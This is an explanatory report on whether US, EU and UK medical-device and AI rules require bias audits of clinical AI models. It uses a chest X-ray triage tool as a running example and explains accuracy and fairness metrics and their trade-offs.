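# Bias audits of deployed clinical AI: what medical-device and AI rules require before and after a model reaches the market

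## How medical AI is approved and supervised, and what a bias audit is

Clinical AI models are computer programs trained on patient data to help clinicians detect disease, estimate risk or decide whom to see first. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom treat many of them as medical devices. A company must therefore produce evidence before it sells such a model and monitor the model's performance afterwards. A bias audit is narrower than these general duties. It is a planned, documented test of whether a model's errors or effects differ between groups of patients, with a stated threshold at which somebody has to act. The question is whether the duties to document, test and monitor these models amount to a duty to audit them for bias once they are in routine use.

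Most of the authorised models work on medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices as well as drugs, keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on that list up to June 2026. This total counts new versions of a product separately; without them it is nearer 1,200. Radiology accounted for 76% of the authorisations, so a chest X-ray tool is a typical example. The yearly number of authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

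### One model, from the developer to the hospital

CXRDetectAI, a program from NeurocareAI in Prosper, Texas, analyses adult chest X-rays for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the chest and can collapse the lung). The hospital's image archive sends each new X-ray to the program, which tags it "critical" or "routine" about nine seconds later in the cloud version. Radiologists can open the critical X-rays first, but they still read every one, and the program marks nothing on the original image. The harm from a biased triage tool would therefore mostly be delay. If the program misses collapsed lungs more often in one group, patients in that group wait longer for a radiologist.

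The manufacturer is legally responsible for the device, including everything done during development. It chooses the training data, runs the tests and writes down the intended purpose (called "intended use" in American law), which states the use, patients and setting the device is meant for. NeurocareAI tested its program on 839 X-rays not used in training and treated the readings of three US radiologists as the correct answers. The FDA reviewed the results and told the company in a letter dated 8 July 2026 that it could market the device. The company remained responsible for the device after authorisation. In the same letter, the FDA (2026) said it had made no finding on compliance with other legal requirements and reminded the company of its continuing duties to report adverse events, run a quality system, correct faults, and review and document design changes.

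Finally, the hospital decides whether to buy the system, which scanners and wards to connect, and how staff should use the tags. Its radiologists remain responsible for the diagnosis. Under EU law, the hospital is a "deployer" and has some duties of its own.

### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

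The usual route for Class II devices is the 510(k), named after the section of the statute that created it. The company must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on the market, called the predicate. Under the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA then "clears" the device, typically without inspecting the manufacturer's premises. NeurocareAI chose as its predicate an earlier triage tool from Lunit, which caught 89.9% of effusions, compared with 96.4% for CXRDetectAI. The FDA describes the standard as comparative in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. A company could therefore meet it with a tool that works unevenly across patient groups, if the predicate does too. Alshahrani found that 1,553 of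 the 1,614 authorisations came through this route. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covered 952 AI devices up to 2024, found a median review time of 134 days.

A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can take the De Novo route. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new class of device and sets "special controls", which are requirements specific to that type (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request*). Later products of the same type can use the first device as a predicate, but they must meet the same special controls, including any that concern patient groups. The FDA created CXRDetectAI's class this way on 13 February 2018, in an order it later wrote into federal regulations (FDA, 2020). Only 40 AI authorisations have been De Novo grants, but 22 of those opened product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices.

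Premarket approval is for Class III devices, which sustain life, are very important for preventing harm to health, or may pose an unreasonable risk. The company must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the FDA that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes this standard as the most stringent. Alshahrani found 21 such approvals on the AI list, with a median review time of 349 days, compared with 264 for De Novo requests.

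### Conformity assessment in Europe, and the British regulator

The EU has no central agency that approves devices. To sell CXRDetectAI there, NeurocareAI would need a conformity assessment under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). A sister regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer declares conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and police the market. A device that is itself an AI system and needs a notified body also counts as a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act, so both laws apply, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical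 devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The manufacturer (the AI Act says "provider") can show compliance with both through the one MDR procedure, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates key implications for medtech*. For medical devices, the AI Act's high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Outside organisations, called approved bodies in Great Britain, do the assessing there too. The EU AI Act is not part of British law, so a British bias audit would have to be based on device rules and other domestic law.

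### Law, guidance and standards

Much of what regulators have written about bias in medical AI is not legally binding, so it matters what kind of document a requirement comes from.

The binding US regulation on triage software, section 892.2080 of the device regulations (available in the eCFR), requires manufacturers to test on "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts" to estimate accuracy and its uncertainty for each cohort. Its example cohorts are defined by confounders, effect modifiers, associated diseases and how staff took the image. The regulation does not name sex, age or ethnicity, though a reviewer could read them into "effect modifiers", and it sets no minimum number of cases.

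Guidance is a regulator's advice on how to meet the law. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, opens with a notice that it binds neither the agency nor the public, and that a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. A company doesn't break the law by departing from guidance, but in practice ignoring it invites questions from the company's reviewer.

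Standards are technical documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies adopt them by choice unless a legislator turns one into law, as has happened with ISO 13485, the standard for device quality systems. When the FDA (2024) cleared a rival chest X-ray tool from the Korean company VUNO, it cited its own rule on design controls. In the 2026 letter to NeurocareAI, it cited clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 because the federal quality regulation now includes the standard. In the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that these standards are late for the AI Act. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*,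 Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, says it expects the delay to make assessments more complex. The AI Act therefore already contains an obligation for providers to set up practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias, but the standards that would spell out a method are delayed.

### Measuring accuracy

The results of NeurocareAI's test for pleural effusion fit into a small table. The counts follow from the published totals and percentages.

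| | Effusion | No effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 238 | 37 | 275 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 555 | 564 |
| Total | 247 | 592 | 839 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 238 of 247, or 96.4%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 555 of 592, or 93.8%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Of the 275 flagged X-rays, 238 showed an effusion, or 86.5%.

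The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Effusions were present in 29% of the test X-rays. In a hospital where they are present in 5%, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 48 correct flags and 59 false ones per 1,000 X-rays, and the positive predictive value would fall to 45%. Two groups of patients with different rates of disease will also have different positive predictive values, even if the model is equally sensitive and specific in both. People disagree about which of these measures should be equal between groups.

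Calibration applies to models that give a probability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. If CXRDetectAI gave a probability for each X-ray, its probabilities would have to average about 87% for flagged patients and 1.6% for unflagged patients to be well calibrated for the patients in the table. In the hospital where 5% of patients have effusions, the same probabilities would be far too high for flagged patients.

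FDA summaries also report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. CXRDetectAI's AUC for effusion was 0.982.

### Why a model that passed can fail a group of patients

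Part of the reason is that a small subgroup has little effect on overall sensitivity. Of the 839 test X-rays, 17 came from patients recorded as Black, and five of those showed an effusion. The program caught all five. Had it missed them all, its overall sensitivity would have dropped from 96.4% to 94.3%, still far above the company's pass mark of 80%. The patient's race was unknown for most of the X-rays.

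For pneumothorax, the same 17 X-rays gave an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.982 for White patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.850 figure (roughly, the range of true values that the data leave plausible) ran from 0.591 to 1. NeurocareAI called the result "statistically fragile" and denied that it pointed to a true disparity. The result is fragile, but an interval that wide can neither establish nor rule out a large disparity. The company also argued that a real demographic bias would show up in both conditions, but its own scanner findings suggest that a weakness can affect only one. Specificity for effusion was 81.0% on Fujifilm machines, compared with 97.9% on Samsung machines, while detection of pneumothorax remained good. The company attributed this to the way Fujifilm equipment renders images.

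The scanner result also shows how differences in equipment can lead to unequal results between patient groups. A hospital that used only Fujifilm X-ray machines would see false alarms in roughly a fifth of its patients without effusion, and if it served a poorer district, those false alarms would affect poorer patients. Clinical practice can have a similar effect. Specificity was 83.3% on X-rays from a teleradiology service, which the company linked to a different mix of cases and to portable X-rays of patients lying down in intensive care and emergency rooms. Specificity was 74.8% among patients with medical devices visible on the X-ray.

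VUNO trained its tool on images from South Korea and an Indian data provider but sells it for use on Americans, which is a reason to look for a weakness, though not proof of one. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) split the test data of three clinical models by patient group and found uneven results behind good overall scores. One model predicted deaths in an American intensive care unit. Its AUC was only slightly lower for Black patients (0.86) than for all patients (0.89). On a stricter score, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity, it got 0.61 for all patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Some of that drop may only reflect the lower death rate among Black patients (9%, against 13% overall), since this score tends to fall when the outcome is rarer. The paper did find a significant difference in favour of White over Black patients,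 but none between men and women.

Software changes too. VUNO's algorithm is "locked", so the same image always gives the same result, but a manufacturer can release a new version that performs better on average and worse for some group. The Congressional Research Service points out that the FDA's system is based on judging a device at one point in time. If the agency authorises a predetermined change control plan together with the device, the manufacturer may make the listed changes later without a new application. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a decline in performance at a new hospital can go unnoticed for months.

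### What a bias audit is, and what it is not

To audit CXRDetectAI, a hospital might take a year of its own X-rays and use the radiologists' final reports as the reference. It would calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for men and women, for each age band and ethnic group, and for each make of scanner. Before seeing the results, it would decide that if either measure falls short by, say, five percentage points in any group, it must tell the manufacturer and stop relying on the tags for that group until someone has explained the gap.

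NeurocareAI's validation study had some of these elements, including tables by age, sex, race, scanner and region, but lacked others. It used a collected test set before any hospital routinely used the product, and only the results for the whole study population had to meet the pass marks. Specificity for effusion fell below the 80% mark among patients with visible medical devices. The company wrote a justification, and the FDA cleared the product.

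A quality check establishes that the software runs as specified, meaning that images arrive, the tag appears in time and the right version is in place. The software can pass this check even if the model misses twice as many collapsed lungs in women as in men. A drift alarm signals that patients, data or results have changed since some earlier date. It can't detect that a group has fared badly since the first day, because nothing has changed, and it may go off over a change that hurts nobody. Under the AI Act, certain deployers also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This is a forecast of which people the system may affect and what could go wrong for them, and a hospital can complete it without measuring any errors.

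US lawmakers have not settled whether the FDA has the authority to require more once a model is in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has ordered the agency to assess its existing authority over performance and patient safety after deployment, and to identify any changes it needs in the law. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the real-world performance of AI devices.

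## Which clinical models the rules cover, and from when

Most of the EU AI Act's duties on clinical models apply only if the model is high-risk, and the FDA's rules apply only if it is a device. If a model is neither, these rules don't require anyone to test it on any group of patients, before or after a hospital starts using it. Many models that influence care are neither, especially in the United States.

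### The European test

For most clinical models, device law determines whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. Article 6(1) sets two conditions. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, Section A, which includes the MDR and the IVDR. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body. A manufacturer therefore has to work out whether its software is a medical device, which risk class it belongs to, and whether that class requires assessment by a notified body.

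Software is a medical device under the MDR if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment. The AI Act's definition of intended purpose, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions, and the MDR's definition is similar. A company therefore makes a medical claim if its brochure describes a program as an early-warning system, even if the instructions call it an administrative tool.

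The MDR sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest, and its Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

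Manufacturers can certify most Class I devices themselves, so in effect Rule 11 decides which medical software is high-risk under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing expects only a narrow group of self-certified devices to fall outside the high-risk category. Any class above I is enough, so the AI Act doesn't depend on which higher class CXRDetectAI belongs in. That class is debatable, because the software only changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, but a patient with a collapsed lung can die waiting. If the EU moved some software down to Class I, that software would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1) without anyone amending the AI Act.

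The European Union narrowed the term "safety component" in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance, automation, performance optimisation or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger somebody. The change helps, for example, the maker of a CT scanner with an AI feature that arranges the menus to suit each operator. It does not affect CXRDetectAI, which meets the first condition of Article 6(1) as a device rather than as a component.

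### Emergency triage and the Annex III route

Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if Annex III lists its use, whether or not the system is a device. The annex covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It also covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare.

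Article 6(3) exempts systems in the annex that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include the automated prediction of aspects of a person's health. A program that ranks emergency patients by predicted need very likely meets that definition.

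American regulators call CXRDetectAI a triage tool, but it sorts images for radiologists, whereas the phrase about triage in Annex III more naturally describes deciding which patient a doctor sees first. If a court or authority read the phrase broadly, the product would be high-risk by both routes. The amended Article 43(3) would then require the provider to follow the device procedure. However, the two routes have different dates, and the article on dates has no rule for choosing between them.

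### The dates, and models already in use

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In the recitals, lawmakers attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when these were ready, according to Taylor Wessing, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. Assessors could still be in short supply. Notified bodies for devices may assess AI systems in the meantime on certain conditions, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the device duties begin. Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to look for bias, already applies.

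Many models in use today may never come under the high-risk duties. Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The recitals apply this rule to the type and model, not to each copy. If NeurocareAI sold one copy of CXRDetectAI to a private hospital in Lyon in June 2028, it could still sell the same version to other private hospitals in 2035, and neither the company nor the hospitals would have high-risk duties for it.

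Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates it with "substantial modification", defined as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. This definition fits old models badly because they never had an AI Act assessment in which the provider could have foreseen a change. A clearer screen layout would presumably not count, but retraining the model on new patients might. Manufacturers therefore have some reason to leave old models unchanged, even where retraining would narrow a gap between groups of patients.

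Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The Act does not define "public authority", and many European hospitals are public bodies. An unchanged model might therefore have to meet the requirements in a state-run hospital but not in a private clinic. The manufacturer's duties under the MDR apply in both settings, whether or not the AI Act's requirements do.

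### Why devices stayed under both laws

The device industry tried hard to avoid this double arrangement. MedTech Europe and BVMed, its German counterpart, wanted the AI requirements to apply to manufacturers only through the MDR and IVDR. Their complaint has some merit, because a device company already has a quality system, a risk management file and a surveillance plan under the MDR, and the AI Act contains its own article on each. The European Parliament sided with the industry and proposed moving the two device regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B, but the final compromise kept them in Section A.

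Almost none of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, and lawmakers are meant to write equivalent requirements into the product's own law. Machinery moved to Section B in July 2026. The reasons given in the recitals are "the specific nature of machinery" and the overlap between the two laws. Device companies had made much the same argument about their own products. The Commission must still add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

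The reply to the industry, also in the recitals, is that the AI Act deals with risks that product law does not address specifically, with bias listed first. Companies can fold the extra work into their existing quality and risk systems, and the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do so. The reply is fairly convincing on bias, because the MDR requires software to perform reliably for its intended use but has no counterpart to the AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias. The industry's case is stronger on quality systems and technical files.

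The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular requirements for particular products if the product law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, before 2 August 2027. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. An act adopted on the last day could take effect as late as February 2028, which would leave manufacturers half a year to adjust.

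That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation and accuracy. It does not cover Article 26 on the duties of deployers, Article 27 on fundamental rights assessments or Article 72 on monitoring after release. The Commission could also struggle to relax the data requirements in Article 10, because it would have to identify an equivalent requirement in the MDR.

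A larger change may come from the Commission's proposal of December 2025 to simplify the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023. It would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of their ordinary assessment. In May 2026 Taylor Wessing still described this revision as forthcoming and expected it to be the main forum for the dispute. If the EU treated devices as it now treats machinery, hospitals would lose their direct duties as deployers unless other rules restored them.

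### The American test

US law has no high-risk category. Software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, unless an exclusion applies. The software exclusions, which Congress enacted in the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, cover administrative support, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support. In FDA's guidance on this last exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), clinical decision support is a broad term that includes alerts, reminders, order sets, data summaries and diagnostic support.

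To escape the device definition, decision support has to meet all four statutory criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and other law firms' summaries set out:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or the signals and patterns that equipment such as an electrocardiograph records.
2. It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
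3. It gives a healthcare professional support or recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

CXRDetectAI falls under the medical-device rules because it analyses images, however well it explains its results on screen. This is probably one reason why radiology dominates the FDA's list of authorised devices. A model that analyses laboratory values and doctors' notes may fall outside the device rules. This distinction has little to do with how likely a model is to be biased.

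The FDA first published final guidance on these criteria in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, joined them in 2025 and wanted the FDA to return to an older reading of the statute that exempted more software, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size.

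The FDA will now exercise enforcement discretion for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. This means the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules, so the maker need not submit any test results, by patient group or otherwise. The exemption is less secure than a statutory one because a later FDA could withdraw it without going to Congress.

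The agency also clarified that repeated or sequential measurements of a signal form a "pattern", but a measurement at a single point in time does not, as AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains.

Two legal articles on JD Supra differ on how the FDA treats software for urgent decisions. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says software for time-critical decisions remains a device, partly because clinicians under pressure tend to over-rely on what a program recommends. *"Deregulation" on the Menu* emphasises that the FDA stopped using time pressure and over-reliance to judge whether software merely supports a recommendation. Both could be right, because a doctor with two minutes to act can hardly review the basis for an alert, so urgent software could still fail the fourth criterion even if the FDA no longer considers urgency under the third.

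The exclusions leave a lot of software outside the rules. In a 2023 survey, about two-thirds of US physicians reported using AI, but federal agencies review only a fraction of the medical AI that affects care, according to *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Every state introduced AI legislation in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks to undo most state AI laws, so it is uncertain how much of the gap the states can fill.

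### Four hard cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and several hospital record systems include a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing it. In the EU, such an alert is a medical device because it has a medical purpose, even when it is part of a larger record system. A literal reading of Rule 11 puts it in Class III, because a wrong decision about sepsis can be fatal. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to the alert from August 2028, unless the same version was already on the market.

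In the United States, the exclusion for patient records doesn't cover the alert, because it leaves out functions that analyse records to diagnose or treat. The alert therefore has to meet the four criteria, and it will usually fail because it tends to use repeated readings of heart rate and blood pressure, which may well form a pattern, and is meant to prompt urgent action. A developer can redesign it, however. The Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* complain that developers remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid showing specific probabilities to stay outside the device rules. The think tank worries that this gives doctors weaker tools. The greater concern for a bias audit is that the redesigned product can contain the same model, with the same errors in the same patients, and never reach an FDA reviewer.

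UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes a related disparity, in which researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than health record vendors for models that do the same job.

When a hospital or other health institution builds a model for its own use, Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts the model from most of the regulation, including notified-body review and CE marking. The institution must still meet the general safety and performance requirements. It must also have a suitable quality system, justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, publish a declaration, and review its experience with the model in clinical use. It may not pass the model to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.

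A model that a hospital builds for its own use under Article 5(5) of device law needs no outside assessment, so it does not seem to meet the second condition of Article 6(1) of the AI Act and would not be high-risk by the device route. An emergency triage model would still be high-risk under Annex III. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes a body that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use, so a hospital that builds its own triage model would have the duties of both provider and deployer from December 2027. The research exemption would not apply once staff used the model in routine care. The drafting also leaves the conformity procedure unclear, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act sends a provider in this position to the procedure in device law, but Article 5(5) of that law exempts the hospital from it.

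US law is less clear about hospital-built models. Whether software is a device depends on its intended use, so a hospital's own model can qualify. But the duty to file a 510(k) applies to those who intend to put a device into commercial distribution, and a hospital that uses its model only internally can argue that it has no such intention.

Some health systems and insurers use a program to rank patients for extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse. The best-known study of bias in a clinical algorithm examined a program of this kind. In Europe, whether such a program is a device depends on its stated purpose. If it predicts which patients will deteriorate, so that doctors can treat them earlier, it probably is one. If it predicts costs so that managers can allocate places, the manufacturer can argue that its purpose is administrative rather than medical. Annex III may still apply if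 a public authority uses the ranking to decide who is eligible for a healthcare service. A private insurer's ranking could fall outside both the device rules and Annex III. The American exclusion for administrative support leads to a similar result, and the US has no equivalent of Annex III. This is probably the most serious of the four gaps because such a program can affect many patients.

AI note-takers listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. In the EU, a program that only transcribes and summarises has no medical purpose of its own, and in the United States, summarising patient data may count as non-device decision support. If the draft proposes a diagnosis that the doctor never voiced, Rule 11 applies in Europe and the four criteria apply in the United States. A software update can add this function to a program that previously only transcribed and summarised. Transcription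 errors can also do harm. If a program mistranscribes patients with a strong accent more often than others, their records will contain more mistakes, and no rule discussed here requires anyone to measure that.

The FDA has begun to consider how to regulate generative AI, the technology behind these note-takers. In 2026 it published a discussion paper that sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the approach but insists that it should not extend to software outside the statutory definition of a device, which would leave ordinary note-takers outside the framework.

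### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Gottlieb returned to the subject in a 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, arguing that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Gottlieb is a partner in a venture capital firm and, as of 2025, sat on the board of the health company Tempus AI. It isn't clear how those interests might affect his view, since lighter rules for hospitals' own models would not clearly benefit companies that sell to hospitals.

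There is a reasonable case for the idea. A centre that trains a model on its own patients avoids the mismatch that arises when a company trains on images from one country and sells in another. A commercial review also makes little sense for a product that nobody will sell. But a model trained on local patients may not work for all of them. A centre that treats few patients from an ethnic group has little data on that group, even if the model works well for everyone else.

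The main objection is that hospitals may not be able to check their own models. Handler (2025) reports in *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* that Robert Califf, another former FDA commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. UC San Diego, which runs an academic medical centre, wrote that health systems lack the expertise and resources to keep AI-related harms from reaching patients. It also wanted requirements to depend on a tool's function and risk, not on who built it. Neither was answering Gottlieb, but both positions count against a framework that relies on hospitals to do this checking.

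Others would centralise oversight. In a discussion published by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman called for a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearHealth, also takes medical licensing as its model, arguing that AI systems that diagnose disease should face re-evaluation, as doctors do throughout their careers. Such a licence could include repeated tests of performance in each group of patients, which is close to a bias audit. It would not cover software that Congress or the FDA had left outside the scheme, so lawmakers would still have to decide what to do about the sepsis alert without an alarm and the program that ranks patients for extra care.

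## What counts as bias in a clinical model

An audit can only find the kind of bias it measures. When people call a clinical model biased, they may mean that its data left out some patients, that it makes more mistakes in one group than in another, that it was built to predict the wrong thing, or that using it breaks discrimination law. These problems often occur together, but any can occur alone.

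### Four problems with the same name

Data are unrepresentative if they include few or no patients from a group the model will be used on. Results for those patients are often worse, but not always. In the data for the American intensive-care model that Roller and colleagues tested, 2% of patients were Asian, 3% Hispanic, 9% Black and 71% White. The AUC was 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for White patients, and neither the Asian nor the Hispanic results differed significantly from the White results. The model did significantly worse for Black patients, even though they made up a larger share of the data than Asian or Hispanic patients, so group size alone can't explain its errors.

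Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model, trained on data that mirror the population, will generally perform unequally across groups (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*). This happens because groups differ in how common a disease is and how it presents.

A model has the wrong target if it predicts something easy to record, such as spending, instead of what doctors care about, such as illness. Such a model can send help to the wrong patients even if its data is complete and its predictions are equally accurate in every group.

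Unlawful discrimination depends on how an organisation treats people and on which characteristics the law protects. A hospital that told staff to ignore a model's alerts for one ethnic group would be discriminating, even if the model worked equally well for everyone. CXRDetectAI is biased in that it gives far more false alarms on Fujifilm machines than on Samsung machines, but no discrimination law protects people according to the scanner a hospital uses. The gap would become a legal matter only if the patients on Fujifilm machines came mostly from a protected group.

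### Four ways to measure equality

In the formulas below, P(flag | ill, A) means the probability that a patient in group A who is ill gets a flag.

- Equal sensitivity: P(flag | ill, A) = P(flag | ill, B)
- Equalised odds: equal sensitivity, and also P(flag | not ill, A) = P(flag | not ill, B)
- Equal predictive value: P(ill | flag, A) = P(ill | flag, B)
- Calibration within groups: P(ill | score s, A) = P(ill | score s, B) = s, for every score s

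In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose equalised odds, which requires equal sensitivity and equal specificity across groups, and call equal sensitivity alone "equal opportunity". In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls equal predictive value "predictive parity". She also uses a looser form of calibration, in which a given score must mean the same risk in both groups but need not be the true risk. A model that reports a 20% risk when the true risk is 40% in both groups would meet her definition but not the stricter one above.

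Sensitivity matters most to a patient who is ill and wants the illness detected, while predictive value matters more to a doctor deciding what to do about a flag. Equalising either measure across patient groups seems reasonable, but equalising both is usually impossible.

Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The illness affects 20% of patients in group A and 5% in group B.

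| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 50 |
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Not ill but flagged | 80 | 95 |
| All flagged | 260 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 32% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly, yet a flag is right about two times in three in group A and one time in three in group B. The reason is easiest to see in odds. If p is the share of patients who are ill and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

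PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

This is a rearrangement of an equation in Chouldechova's paper. The last fraction is 9 in both groups, because 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The odds of illness before the test are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 19 in group B. The model multiplies both by 9, so the odds after the test still differ between the groups.

To raise the predictive value in group B to 69% while keeping sensitivity at 90%, the manufacturer would have to raise specificity in that group to 97.9%, and the model would no longer satisfy equalised odds. Raising sensitivity alone would hardly help, since even a model that detected every ill patient in group B would have a predictive value of only 34% at the current specificity.

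Calibration leads to the same conflict. If the model gave calibrated probabilities, a flagged patient would have a predicted risk of 69% in group A and 32% in group B. A hospital that acted on every risk above 50% would then catch 90% of the ill patients in group A and none in group B, even though the probabilities would be correct in both groups.

### The impossibility result

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a model can meet three fairness requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. The requirements are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. A model that nearly meets all three must predict almost perfectly, or the condition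 must be almost equally common in both groups. The theorem covers any method of giving scores, including a doctor's judgment.

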